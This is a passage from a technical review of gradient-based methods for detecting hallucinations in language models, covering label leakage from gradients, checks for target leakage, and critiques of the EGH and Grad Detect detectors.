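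*iDLG* (Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen, 2020) used the sign rule to recover labels from shared gradients, assuming that an attacker sees only the gradients of the weights. The last-layer weights for class $i$ have the gradient $(p_i - q_i)\,a$, where $a$ is the layer's input. Since $a$ is the same for all classes, the correct class's gradient points the opposite way from all the others. An earlier method searched for an image and a label that would reproduce the gradient, and it found the right label 79% to 90% of the time on three image datasets. The sign rule found it every time, even on a dataset of faces with 5,749 classes.

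The networks in this experiment had random weights and could not classify the images, so the labels could only have come from the loss target. The rule requires a separate gradient for each example, because averaging over a batch mixes the labels. This requirement limits the rule's use as an attack, but a truthfulness probe normally receives individual gradients.

The True/False case has a close parallel in Li, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Label Leakage and Protection in Two-party Split Learning*. In their main example, a media platform knows what its users have viewed, and an advertiser knows who bought the product. The platform runs the first layers of a shared network and sends the resulting hidden states to the advertiser. The advertiser runs the rest, computes the loss and returns the gradient with respect to those hidden states. For a label $y$ of 0 or 1 and a predicted probability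 $\tilde p$, this gradient is

$$g = (\tilde p - y)\,\nabla h$$

where $\nabla h$ is the derivative of the remaining network's output and doesn't depend on $y$. The sign of $\tilde p - y$ is negative for every buyer and positive for everyone else.

Li, Sun and colleagues scored each user by how closely the direction of the user's gradient matched that of one known buyer's gradient. In the first 500 training steps, this score ranked buyers above non-buyers with an AUROC of 1.0. Using only the gradient's norm kept the AUROC above 0.9, because the network usually assigned a lower probability to the correct answer for buyers than for non-buyers. The platform had no access to the layers on the advertiser's side.

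A probe might read gradients from a layer far from the loss, where the signal could be weaker. Liu and Lyu (2022), in *Clustering Label Inference Attack against Practical Split Learning*, tested this possibility on six image datasets. They took gradients with respect to hidden states, normalised them, and grouped them into as many clusters as there were classes. They then used one labelled example per cluster to identify its class. They did this for gradients from both the last layer and the first.

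| Dataset | Classes | Network's test accuracy | Labels recovered, last layer | Labels recovered, first layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 10 | 98% | 100% | 99.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10 | 90% | 100% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 79% | 100% | 74.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 50% | 100% | 22.1% |
| Dogs vs. Cats | 2 | 88% | 100% | 99.0% |
| Cancer detection | 2 | 81% | 100% | 96.4% |

On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, gradients from layers farther from the loss reveal labels less reliably, although even 22.1% is more than 20 times the accuracy of guessing among 100 classes. The last-layer results depend little on the network's accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the network classified only half of the test images correctly, but its last-layer gradients revealed every training label. Clustering the hidden states from the same layer, which don't contain the loss target, recovered 81% of the training labels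 and 26% of the test labels.

Gradients also reveal labels in language models. Zmushko and colleagues fine-tuned DeBERTa on SST-2, a set of sentences labeled as positive or negative in sentiment, and reduced the gradients with respect to the hidden states to two dimensions. The examples formed a separate group for each label, so simple clustering would reveal which sentences shared a label. An attacker would then only need to learn which group was positive. The hidden states themselves didn't separate the labels at first, and did so only as training progressed.

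They then hid the label by adding large random vectors to the gradients before sending them to the server. A tree-based classifier trained on the masked gradients fitted its training examples perfectly but classified at most 50.4% of a balanced test set correctly. The noise would also have hidden any other signal in the gradients, so this result doesn't measure how much of the original separation came from the labels.

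### Legitimate uses of the reference answer

Researchers still need reference answers to label training examples and to score the detector's predictions on test questions. Kamat and colleagues, for example, average the gradients of labeled examples into stored prototypes, but for a new question they need only a gradient towards a fixed reply. Target leakage occurs when any classifier input for a test question depends on that question's reference answer.

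A detector may also use the text it is judging as the loss target. For the statement "The capital of France is Paris", it can compute the loss on "Paris" because that word appears in the statement, just as it would use "Lyon" if the statement were "The capital of France is Lyon". In a multiple-choice test, it can likewise compute gradients towards all the options, but not towards only the correct one, because picking that option out requires knowing the answer.

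Some leaks are less obvious. A language model that grades answers has usually seen the reference answer, so its written explanation is not a safe loss target. A sampled answer is also unsafe if the researchers selected it because it matched the reference answer. Subtracting the average gradient of all true answers from the gradient of each true test answer would also leak the label, even if the original gradients were label-free.

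### Checks for a leak

The most direct way to check whether a detector depends on the reference answers is to delete them from the test data and run it. If it can no longer compute its features, its test score does not measure how well it would work in real use. Researchers can also replace the reference answers with wrong ones and see whether the features change. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) includes this second check in a study of hallucinations in diffusion language models, which produce text by gradually removing noise. Corrupting the field that held the correct answers changed the features by exactly 0.0.

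Shuffling the labels is another common check, but it would not catch a leaky gradient. For every AUROC above 0.85, *PARALLAX* (2026) shuffles the test labels 30 times and checks that the average AUROC falls to about 0.5. The average would fall for any detector, because shuffling breaks the link between features and labels whether that link is genuine or a leak. *bioLeak* (2026), which describes a software package for finding leakage, combines such a test with separate diagnostics for target leakage because no single component identifies leakage in all settings.

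*PARALLAX* also computes a confidence interval for each high score and compares the detector with one that reads only the text. A detector that uses the gradient towards the reference answer would probably pass both checks, because its score would be stable and far above the text baseline. The comparison with text helps detect a different kind of leakage, clues in the wording of a benchmark, which *Judging by the Cover* (2026) documents.

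A better test is to randomise the target before computing the gradient. In the True/False task, one can toss a coin for each statement and use the result as both the loss target and the probe's label. The statement doesn't predict the toss, so a sound detector should score about 0.5, while a probe on the leaky gradient still scores 1.0. For open questions, one can compute each gradient towards the reference answer to a different question and keep the original labels. The probe then cannot compare the model's answer with the right one, but any signal from the model's own computation may remain.

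An untrained model provides a further check, as in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues. Its weights are random, so a probe should be no more accurate on it than the wording of the statements allows. If the probe is more accurate than that in the True/False task, the target is the likely cause. The check is weaker for open questions, because an untrained model spreads its probability almost evenly over tens of thousands of tokens, which makes the norm of $p - e_t$ close to 1 for every target. A probe that relies on the norm would therefore fail on the untrained model but could still exploit the leak in the trained one.

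To measure how much a leak contributes, researchers can compute the gradient for every candidate answer in the same way. For the France question, the norms are 1.07 for Paris, 0.37 for Lyon and 1.16 for Rome. The classifier receives all three in an order that doesn't depend on which city is correct, so its input still includes the gradient towards the correct answer but doesn't identify it. If its AUROC drops from 0.99 to 0.75, the leak accounts for the difference. When a question has no fixed options, researchers can sample several candidates from the model.

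Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, use a symmetric comparison of this kind to find errors in training data. Their problem is that a network trained for long enough memorises wrong labels, after which it predicts them confidently and their loss is small. For an example with the label $y$, they take the gradient $g(y)$ of the weights in the last four blocks and keep only how its magnitude is distributed:

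$$\alpha(y) = \frac{|g(y)|}{\|g(y)\|_1}$$

They compare this pattern with the average pattern of every class. The margin is the pattern's similarity to the average of class $y$ minus its highest similarity to the average of any other class. They then relabel the example as the other class it most resembles, recompute the gradient and flag the example if the margin has increased. The gradient for a picture of a cat labeled "dog" combines a cat's activations with the error signal for "dog", so it fits neither class well. Relabeling the picture "cat" improves the fit.

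The method computes both gradients in the same way and without the true labels, which Li, Fan and colleagues used only to score the result. On a set of images, about 40% of which human annotators had mislabeled, the method separated wrong from right labels with an AUROC of 0.95 to 0.97 after the networks had memorised nearly all the errors. The loss and the gradient norm reached only 0.74 to 0.76.

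### What a label-free gradient can add

With a label-free target, the weights and the text completely determine the gradient, so it adds no information to them. Any advantage it has would be over a probe that receives only a small part of the model's computation.

A gradient towards the model's most likely next token adds no information when it is taken at the final hidden state of the last position, because that hidden state determines the prediction, the chosen token and therefore the gradient. At layer 20 of a 32-layer model, however, the gradient has passed through the 12 later layers, which a probe on the hidden state does not use, so it reflects how sensitive the rest of the network is to that hidden state.

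The gradient at a token can also depend on the tokens after it. In "What is the capital of Australia?", the hidden state at "capital" is the same whichever country follows, but the loss depends on the country, so the gradient at "capital" can change if the question is about France instead.

In principle, a large enough classifier could work out what the remaining layers do from all the hidden states at layer 20. A small probe trained on a few thousand labeled examples can't, but a gradient may give it the same information in a form it can use. The mislabeling study by Li, Fan and colleagues offers some evidence for this. They ran their method on 11 sets of noisy labels with one type of network. Once the network had memorised the labels, the method reached an average AUROC of 0.958 with gradients from four blocks, but only 0.654 with the gradient of the final classification layer, which one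 can compute from the final features and output probabilities alone.

Results also depended on how the same gradients were processed. On the set with 40% human errors, the normalised magnitudes reached 0.965 in this network, compared with 0.784 without normalisation and 0.765 with the signs kept.

Truthfulness detection may not see a similar gain. After only two passes through the training data, when the network had memorised few of the errors, the final layer alone reached 0.957. The deeper gradients were useful mainly because memorisation had removed the signal from the final features, and it isn't clear that anything comparable happens when a language model answers a question wrongly. The method was also weaker on text classification, with an average AUROC of 0.723 across nine combinations of model and dataset, though the other scores available from the final model averaged between 0.53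 and 0.58. It also relies on an average gradient for each class, and open questions have no fixed set of classes. EleutherAI's *mad research update* reports that adding gradient-based estimates to the activations did not significantly improve accuracy on a different task, detecting anomalous behavior in fine-tuned versions of Mistral 7B.

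## Gradients that measure reliance on the question

If a loss compares two of the model's own predictions, its gradient can be computed without a correct answer as a target. *Embedding and Gradient Say Wrong* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes EGH, an early detector based on this idea. EGH runs a model on the same answer twice, once with the question before it and once without. A classifier then receives the change in the hidden states and a gradient of the difference between the predictions.

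### The assumption

Hu and colleagues assume that a model relies less on its input when it hallucinates. Removing the question should then change the model's predictions less for a hallucinated answer than for a sound one.

Take the reply "The capital is Sydney" to the question about Australia. Suppose that after "The capital is", the model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.55, "Canberra" 0.35 and everything else 0.10. Without the question it can't know which country is meant, so suppose the values are 0.05, 0.02 and 0.93. If $p$ is the prediction with the question and $q$ the one without it, and all the other tokens count as one, the divergence from the first section, known as the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, is

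$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=0.55\log\frac{0.55}{0.05}+0.35\log\frac{0.35}{0.02}+0.10\log\frac{0.10}{0.93}\approx 2.10$$

This example also shows a weakness in the assumption, because "Sydney" is wrong but still depends heavily on the question. The model assigns it a high probability only after processing "Australia". The divergence at this position would be the same if the reply continued with "Canberra", since the model makes both predictions before it processes the city. The divergence can differ between the two replies only from the city's own token onwards.

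The assumption better fits what Hu and colleagues call input-conflicting hallucinations, in which a model answers from past experience without really using the question, like a student who recognises the type of exam question and writes down the usual answer. "Sydney" is instead what they call a fact-conflicting hallucination, an answer that contradicts the facts.

### The algorithm

For a question and an answer, EGH works as follows:

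1. Run the model on the question followed by the answer, and again on the answer alone. The answer's tokens are the same in both runs, so their positions can be matched.
2. At each answer token, take the difference between the two last-layer hidden states. This is $E$, which has 4,096 entries in LLaMA-2-7B.
3. Compute the KL divergence between the two next-token predictions and backpropagate it to the embeddings. The resulting gradient, $G$, has as many entries as $E$.
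4. Add the two vectors with a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, and average over the answer's tokens.
5. Feed the average to a three-layer neural network $f$, which predicts whether the answer is a hallucination.

As a formula, for an answer $A$ of $|A|$ tokens:

$$\hat y = f\!\left(\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{t=1}^{|A|}\big[\lambda E_t+(1-\lambda)\,G_t\big]\right)$$

None of these steps uses the reference answer, so $G$ is a label-free gradient, and EGH can run on test data that has no reference answers.

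The gradient at the logits confirms this. If it flows through the prediction made without the question, it equals $q-p$. This has the same form as $p-e_t$ in the previous section, with the prediction made with the question in place of the correct token. In the example, the entries are −0.50 at "Sydney", −0.33 at "Canberra" and +0.83 for everything else. They reflect how likely the model considers each city, but not which one is correct.

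It is unclear which layer $G$ belongs to in step 3, because Hu and colleagues also use "embedding" for last-layer hidden states. The choice matters because, as in the previous section, a gradient at the last layer adds no information beyond the final hidden states, while one at the input embeddings also reflects the sensitivity of all 32 layers. The paper seems to have no public code, so this is hard to settle.

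### The Taylor expansion

Hu and colleagues justify the use of $E$ and $G$ with a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point from its value and derivatives there. Let $h_0$ be the final hidden state without the question and $h$ the one with it, so that $E=h-h_0$. Let $D(h)$ be the divergence between the predictions that follow from $h$ and from $h_0$. Then

$$D(h)=D(h_0)+\nabla D(h_0)\cdot E+\tfrac12\,E^{\top}F\,E+\dots$$

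where $F$ contains the second derivatives at $h_0$. The method is supposed to rest on the first-order term, which combines a gradient with the difference in hidden states. But at $h_0$ the two predictions coincide, so the divergence is zero. Since a divergence is never negative, this is also its minimum, and the gradient there is zero too. Read literally, the first-order term vanishes and the expansion begins with the second-order term.

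The implementation avoids this by computing the gradient of the divergence between the two actual predictions. These normally differ, so $G$ is not zero.

Suppose a model has only two tokens, each with a probability of 0.5 without the question, and the question raises the first token's logit by 1, which gives it a probability of 0.73. The divergence between the two distributions is 0.111. Its slope is 0 at the starting point, so a first-order estimate from there is 0. At the end point the slope is 0.197, and multiplying it by the logit change of 1 gives 0.197, which is too large. Half of that, 0.098, is fairly close because the divergence is roughly quadratic near its minimum, so its slope grows roughly in proportion to the distance from it.

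A gradient at the end point can therefore help to estimate how much the model relied on the question. If $E$ and $G$ belong to the same layer, the estimate is half their product, but EGH uses the weighted sum $\lambda E+(1-\lambda)G$. This sum does not follow from the expansion, so the case for it has to come from the experiments.

### Results

The main experiments use LLaMA-2-7B on the four parts of HaluEval. The table gives accuracy, with SAPLMA, the probe on hidden states, for comparison.

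| HaluEval task | SAPLMA | EGH | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 95.31% | 97.19% | 1.88 |
| Dialogue | 73.59% | 77.10% | 3.51 |
| Summaries | 93.68% | 95.08% | 1.40 |
| General queries | 79.23% | 83.01% | 3.78 |

EGH outperforms SAPLMA on every task, and on question answering it makes 40% fewer errors. On the general replies in the last row, however, both methods are less accurate than a detector that never reports a hallucination. Such a detector would be right 83.7% of the time, because only 815 of the 5,000 replies contain one. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this imbalance and regard the weak result as normal.

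The high scores on question answering and summaries are weak evidence for the assumption. SAPLMA runs the model only once and doesn't compare its states with and without the question, yet it reaches 95.31% on question answering. So a detector can tell most true answers from false ones in this dataset without measuring how much the answer relied on the question.

Hu and colleagues also tested the assumption more directly by computing the divergence itself on 1,000 examples sampled from each task. As predicted, it was lower for hallucinated answers, averaging $6.7\times10^{-5}$ compared with $9.6\times10^{-5}$ for non-hallucinated answers. (The values are tiny, perhaps because the code averages over the whole vocabulary.) But the standard deviation among the non-hallucinated answers was also $9.6\times10^{-5}$, more than three times the gap between the averages. A logistic regression on the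 divergence and the cross-entropy between the two predictions reached 67.71% on question answering and 63.00% on summaries, about 30 points below EGH.

Their explanation is that turning hidden states into probabilities discards a lot of information. That is surely true, but the discarded information may not concern reliance on the question. A three-layer network with thousands of inputs can pick up any regular difference between the two groups of answers, including differences in style, which may exist in HaluEval because ChatGPT was instructed to write its false answers. *Grounding Probes* (2026) uses a linear probe for a related reason. A multilayer probe can compute the target itself, so its score is weaker evidence of what the hidden states already represent.

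Two further benchmarks test the approach outside HaluEval. The SelfCheckGPT dataset consists of passages that GPT-3 wrote about people, with a label for each sentence. A classifier trained on HaluEval did about as well there as earlier methods, as measured by the area under the precision-recall curve. It beat them by 2 to 3 points only after training on 10% of this dataset. Its performance before that extra training suggests that it had learned more than patterns specific to HaluEval.

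The HADES task is to decide whether a marked word or phrase in a text is hallucinated. Hu and colleagues applied EGH to this task with three smaller and older language models and reached 71.3% accuracy with GPT-2, 73.0% with BERT and 72.6% with RoBERTa. They report improvements over the benchmark's own classifiers built on the same models. These scores are far below the 97% on question answering, which again suggests that HaluEval's questions are unusually easy for this sort of classifier.

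### What the gradient adds

The weight $\lambda$ lets researchers test the two ingredients separately. Hu and colleagues ran this test only on dialogue, because accuracy on question answering and summaries was already too high for the differences to show.

| $\lambda$ | Input to the classifier | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | gradient alone | 74.22% | 75.36 |
| 0.2 | mixture | 75.47% | 76.62 |
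| 0.5 | mixture | 77.12% | 77.74 |
| 0.8 | mixture | 77.39% | 78.28 |
| 1.0 | hidden states alone | 76.54% | 76.68 |

The best mixture is 0.85 percentage points more accurate than the hidden states alone. Its F1 score, which balances missed hallucinations against false alarms, is 1.6 points higher. Hu and colleagues conclude that both features contribute, but that the hidden states contribute more.

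Even this modest gain is uncertain. The table gives one figure per setting, with no confidence interval, and 77.39% is the highest of the four scores obtained using the gradient. The main results give 77.10% for what should be the same setting, which would reduce the gain to 0.56 points. The difference between the two figures suggests that repeating the experiment can shift accuracy by a few tenths of a point.

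Most of EGH's advantage over SAPLMA on dialogue seems to come from comparing the hidden states of the two runs rather than from the gradient. The difference in hidden states alone scores 2.95 points above SAPLMA's 73.59%, which is more than three quarters of EGH's total gain.

The gradient alone also beats SAPLMA, by 0.63 points, so it is useful, but it probably contains much the same information as the hidden states. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, found a similar pattern for hidden states. They combined the output-side information available at inference time into a strong baseline. Adding hidden states to it raised the AUROC by only about 0.004 on open-ended generation and 0.039 on multiple-choice questions. A signal can therefore score well on its own and still add little to a detector that already has other inputs.

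The way EGH combines the two vectors may also obscure how useful the gradient is. $E$ is a change in a hidden state, while $G$ measures how fast the divergence changes, so their entries can differ greatly in scale. A weight of 0.8 on $E$ therefore doesn't mean that $E$ supplies 80% of the result. Once the vectors are added, the network can't separate their contributions to each entry. Concatenating them would avoid this but double the number of inputs. The ablation shows that adding the gradient to the hidden states helps little, but it doesn't establish that the gradient itself is of little use.

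The backward pass also takes extra time and memory, which Hu and colleagues name as the main limitation of their method. Judging by the dialogue figures, dropping the gradient would avoid this and lower accuracy by less than one point.

### Text from other models

The assumption is about what happens inside a model while it generates a hallucination. In the HaluEval experiments, however, ChatGPT generated the answers and LLaMA-2-7B only processed them. Any lack of attention to the question would have occurred in ChatGPT, whose hidden states nobody outside OpenAI can access. EGH measures how much the question changes LLaMA-2's predictions for text that LLaMA-2 might never have produced.

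Such a measurement can still be useful, because a reader can often see that an answer doesn't fit the question, whoever wrote it. *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (2026) makes this argument for answers based on a source document, where the reader has both the document and the answer. Tan, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *InterpDetect*, offer some evidence for it. They scored how much a small model used the document and how much it used its own stored knowledge. Classifiers trained on these scores also worked on answers written by the much larger GPT-4.1-mini.

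The argument is weaker for errors about facts that appear in no document, which are the kind that matter for "Sydney". If ChatGPT gives a wrong date from memory, LLaMA-2 can detect the error only if it has learned the right one. Hu and colleagues similarly don't expect EGH to detect factual errors well in the general queries, because the questions are short and common, the typical error contradicts the facts, and EGH has no external knowledge base to check against.

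### Later work on the same comparison

No independent replication of EGH seems to exist. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) presents it as the gradient-based approach to detection and repeats its claim to state-of-the-art results without testing it. Later studies have tested EGH's main idea, but without the gradient, mostly on retrieval-augmented generation, where a system finds documents and the model answers from them. These studies remove the documents and keep the question.

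Furumai, Haruta and colleagues (2026), in *CORTEX*, use almost the same $E$ as EGH, which they don't cite and apparently didn't know of. They run an open model on an answer with and without the documents and take the difference between the last-layer states at every token. A small neural network then classifies each token separately, so the method can mark the hallucinated part of a long answer.

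Furumai and colleagues also correct for a problem that affects EGH. Once an answer has stated a fact from a document, later tokens can build on that statement, so removing the document barely changes them even though they are well supported. To correct for this, they average the earlier tokens' changes, weighted by the current token's attention to each, and subtract the result from the current token's own change. The network receives both the original and the corrected change. Finally, they smooth the scores along the text, because hallucinated tokens tend to occur in runs.

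On the question-answering part of RAGTruth, a dataset in which people marked the hallucinated passages, the difference in states alone reached a token-level AUROC of 0.907 with Qwen3-8B, compared with 0.882 for SAPLMA adapted to single tokens and 0.937 for the full CORTEX method. The results are mixed for whole answers, which EGH judges. With the same model, full CORTEX scored higher than SAPLMA on RAGTruth (0.908 to 0.860) but slightly lower on HalluRAG, another dataset (0.863 to 0.870). However, unlike SAPLMA, CORTEX wasn't trained on labels for whole answers. Like the EGH ablation, these results suggest that comparing states adds something to an ordinary probe, and that the amount depends on the task.

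Bouke (2026), in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, leaves out hidden states as well and uses only probabilities. The main score for a sentence is how much the documents raise the average log-probability of its tokens:

$$\mathrm{gap}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log\frac{a_t}{b_t}$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens in the sentence, $a_t$ is the probability of token $t$ when the model sees the documents, and $b_t$ is its probability when the model doesn't. A low gap counts as a sign of hallucination. Versions of this score for whole summaries and answers predate EGH, and Bouke applies it to single sentences.

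Unlike the divergence, the gap depends on which token the answer contains. With the question about Australia in place of the documents, "Sydney" has a gap of $\log(0.55/0.05)=2.40$ and "Canberra" has one of 2.86. If "London" has a probability of 0.001 with the question and 0.01 without it, its gap is −2.30. The score would flag "London", which is unrelated to the question, but accept both Australian cities, one of which is wrong.

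On RAGTruth, with a 14-billion-parameter model processing the answers, the gap separated unsupported from supported sentences with an AUROC of 0.745. Two scores based on the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of the KL divergence, reached 0.65 and 0.61, below perplexity at 0.66. This fits the weak results Hu and colleagues obtained from divergence alone. Divergence probably performs poorly because its value at the decisive position does not depend on which token comes next.

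The gap fell to 0.603 on RAGBench, a collection of short-answer questions. Bouke gives as one reason that the model can often answer from memory, so removing the documents changes little even when the answer is correct and well supported. A detector based on reliance would wrongly flag such an answer as a hallucination. This is the opposite of the failure on "Sydney", a false answer that does depend on the input. RAGBench also has the longest documents, many of which had to be cut.

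More recent gradient methods keep the question in place instead of comparing results with and without it. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) adds random noise to the question's embedding and measures how much the gradient changes. It targets confident errors, which EGH's assumption doesn't cover. Kamat and colleagues compute gradients towards fixed replies.

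## Gradients towards fixed replies

Kamat and colleagues' method, Grad Detect, uses the same loss target for every question. For example, a researcher appends "Sure" or "Unfortunately" to "What is the capital of Australia?" and computes how the model's weights should change to make that reply more likely. It isn't obvious why this gradient would help detect factual errors, and the clearest argument for using fixed replies comes from a different task.

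### Fixed replies and unsafe prompts

Two years earlier, *GradSafe* (Xie, Fang and colleagues, 2024) had used "Sure" as the loss target to detect unsafe prompts. Kamat and colleagues don't cite it. With Llama 2 7B, Xie and colleagues found rows and columns of the weight matrices where the gradients for unsafe prompts pointed in similar directions and those for safe prompts did not. They needed only two unsafe prompts, such as a request for fake news, and two safe ones, such as a request for a cake recipe, to select these slices and store an average unsafe gradient. A new prompt's score is the cosine similarity between its gradient and the stored one, averaged across the slices.

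On XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts, the area under the precision-recall curve was 0.936. Llama Guard, a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned on about 10,000 examples for this task, reached 0.889. Random guessing would give about 0.44.

Xie and colleagues suggest that "Sure" works because it conflicts with the model's training to refuse such requests, so the gradient concentrates on the weights responsible for refusals. Their other results fit this explanation. "I'm sorry" worked almost as well (0.914), but the neutral reply "I" scored only 0.687. The score fell to 0.574 with the version of Llama 2 that had not been trained to refuse.

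This explanation also applies to questions that a model declines to answer, but much less clearly to factual errors. Training does not make "Sure" a worse start to a wrong answer than to a right one, unless the model has some internal sign that it lacks the relevant information.

### From gradients to a prediction

Kamat and colleagues first have the model answer a set of questions and sort them into three classes $c$: correct, incorrect and not answered. For each question $x$ and fixed reply $r$, they compute the average cross-entropy loss over the reply's tokens. They backpropagate it to one matrix in each layer, the down-projection of the feed-forward block. A feed-forward block expands the hidden state into a longer vector, and the down-projection turns that vector back into an update of the hidden state. If $G_l(x,r)$ is the gradient for this matrix at layer $l$, the prototype of a class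 is the average over its labeled questions $S_c$:

$$\bar G_l^{\,c} = \frac{1}{|S_c|}\sum_{i\in S_c} G_l(x_i,r)$$

A new question receives one similarity per layer and class,

$$s_l^{\,c}(x) = \frac{\langle G_l(x,r),\,\bar G_l^{\,c}\rangle}{\|G_l(x,r)\|\;\|\bar G_l^{\,c}\|}$$

where the angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. The similarity is 1 if the two gradients point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Their lengths don't matter.

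Suppose a layer had only three weights, with a prototype of (3, 1, 0) for correct answers and (1, 3, 0) for incorrect ones. A new question with the gradient (2, 1, 0) has a similarity of 0.99 to the first prototype and 0.71 to the second, so it looks like a question the model will get right.

Real gradients probably differ less than this. As long as the model gives "Sure" little probability, the derivative of the loss with respect to the logit for "Sure" is close to −1 for every question, so all the gradients share a large component. If the third entry is 10 in all three vectors, the similarities become 0.996 and 0.977. The classifier then has to rely on small differences between high similarities.

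For a 28-layer model, three similarities per layer reduce a gradient with up to billions of entries to 84 numbers. A small transformer takes these numbers as a sequence of layers and predicts the class. Training it takes about 15 minutes on one GPU.

Kamat and colleagues do not make clear how many prototype classes they use. They say that a single class, such as "correct", is enough in practice, which would give one similarity per layer. But they also describe the input as one similarity per layer and class, and they state in an appendix that even the task of separating correct from incorrect answers uses all three prototypes.

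### What the similarities compare

The formula for weight gradients in the first section shows where the information in these similarities comes from. Take the last layer and a reply of one token. Only the position that predicts the reply contributes, so the gradient is $a^{\top}\delta$, where $a$ is the activation that enters the down-projection and $\delta$ is the error signal. For two questions, the cosine similarity then splits into two factors:

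$$\cos(a_1^{\top}\delta_1,\;a_2^{\top}\delta_2) = \cos(a_1,a_2)\cdot\cos(\delta_1,\delta_2)$$

The first factor compares activations from the forward pass, which a probe could read without a loss or backward pass. The second compares error signals. Apart from the final normalisation, each error signal is the average of the token vectors, weighted by the model's predicted probabilities, minus the vector for "Sure". The question therefore affects it only through the prediction of the next token. If the model is about to write "The capital of Australia is Sydney", that prediction is mostly about the word "The".

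In earlier layers, several positions contribute and the error signals also reflect the computation in later layers, so the similarity doesn't separate as cleanly into activations and error signals. It still depends on both, so part of Grad Detect's success may come from comparing activations with those of labeled questions. Using activations in place of gradients, with the same prototypes and classifier, would show how much the backward pass adds. Kamat and colleagues don't report this test.

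Their comparisons suggest that the choice of reply and prototype class matters little. They trained classifiers on all twelve combinations, and accuracy varied by less than 2 points. They did not try a neutral reply such as "I", which had performed poorly for unsafe prompts. The choice of labeled questions for the prototypes mattered more. Accuracy fell by 1 to 2 points when they averaged over only the questions on which the model was confident, and by 6 points when they averaged over only the uncertain ones.

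### The missing test set

Labeled prototypes don't cause target leakage as long as no test question contributes to them. If one does, its label determines which prototype contains its gradient, so its similarity to the prototypes reveals the label.

Suppose the gradients contain no information about correctness. Each of two classes has 100 gradients, all of length 1 and at right angles to one another. Each prototype has a length of 0.1. A question's similarity to the prototype that includes it is 0.01/0.1 = 0.1, and its similarity to the other is 0. A classifier could therefore label all 200 questions correctly, but a new question whose gradient is also at right angles to the others would have a similarity of 0 to both prototypes.

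Kamat and colleagues balance the classes, then split the examples in half, using one half to form the prototypes and the other to train the classifier. This rightly keeps the training questions out of the prototypes, but neither the main text nor the appendices describe a separate test set. They mention a held-out development set only for choosing the classifier's settings, which they did with one model and one dataset. They also use early stopping, which needs held-out examples too. In the appendix, they give the official split of one dataset into training, validation and test questions, but they don't say whether the results follow it.

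Accuracies of 71% to 78% suggest that the classifier wasn't tested on examples it had memorised. But if Kamat and colleagues used the same held-out examples to decide when to stop training and to measure accuracy, the results would be somewhat too high. Their main results are also for "the best category", and choosing the best of several similar configurations raises the reported accuracy a little more, probably by less than the two-point range across all twelve configurations.

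### Results on four datasets

The experiments cover eleven instruction-tuned models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Falcon3, Gemma 3 and SmolLM3 families. Besides TriviaQA and TruthfulQA, Kamat and colleagues use SciQ (science exam questions) and PopQA (questions about little-known people and things). The table gives the range across the eleven models.

| Dataset | Correct or incorrect: accuracy | AUROC | Answered or not: accuracy |
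|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 73.2–77.8% | 0.81–0.86 | 96.2–99.5% |
| SciQ | 71.3–75.9% | 0.78–0.84 | 95.8–99.3% |
| PopQA | 73.0–77.5% | 0.80–0.86 | 95.2–99.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 72.9–77.4% | 0.80–0.86 | 94.4–98.7% |

Within each family, larger models have higher scores. Kamat and colleagues attribute this to richer internal representations.

The abstention scores in the last column are impressive but hard to interpret. Kamat and colleagues compare Grad Detect with other methods only on correctness, so it is unknown whether a simpler method would predict abstention as well. The wording of a question may often be enough to predict it. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) discusses a dataset of unanswerable questions such as "Do you like to go to the mountains?", which anyone can recognise as such without knowing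 anything about the model. Once the model has replied, its text also usually shows whether it declined.

The results for all three classes together don't fit those for the other two tasks. For Qwen2.5 3B on TriviaQA, the classifier for abstention is 98.2% accurate and the one for correctness 76.2%. Applied one after the other to three classes of equal size, they should correctly label about 98% of the abstentions and 75% of the answered questions, or about 83% overall. The three-way classifier reaches only 75.1%. A third class that is nearly always easy to recognise should raise the accuracy, but Kamat and colleagues conclude from the closeness of 75.1% to 76.2% that it adds almost no error. Either the three-way classifier is much worse than the other two combined, or the classes were not balanced in this task.

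### A prediction about the question

Grad Detect's input depends only on the question, the fixed reply and the model, not on the answer the model generates. It therefore predicts whether the model will answer a question correctly, but it can't be used to check whether a particular answer is true.

This makes little difference in the experiments, because the model always picks its most likely token and so gives one answer per question. If a model samples its answers, though, it might write "Sydney" once and "Canberra" the next time, and Grad Detect would give both the same score. On the dataset by Servedio and colleagues, where half the sampled answers to each question are correct, its AUROC would be about 0.5. Grad Detect also can't identify the false sentence in a longer answer. But it can run before the model has written anything, when a system could still look up the facts or decline to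 answer.

A predictor of this kind may succeed just by recognising types of question. Seo and colleagues distinguish question-side information, such as the topic or the number of options, from model-side information, such as whether the model has the relevant knowledge. They found that LLaMA-3-8B was mostly right in some domains of ParaRel, a set of factual questions, and mostly wrong in others, so a predictor can score well there by recognising the domain. Recognising questions with two options can help in a similar way, because even a guess is right half the time.

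They therefore estimate how well a predictor would do with question-side information alone, and subtract this from its actual performance:

$$\text{model-side effect} \;\approx\; \text{performance with both} \;-\; \text{performance with question-side information only}$$

They report that existing methods depend heavily on the question side by this measure, and that such methods generalise poorly to new domains. The subtraction assumes that the two effects add up, which is only roughly true when the same hint is available from both sides.

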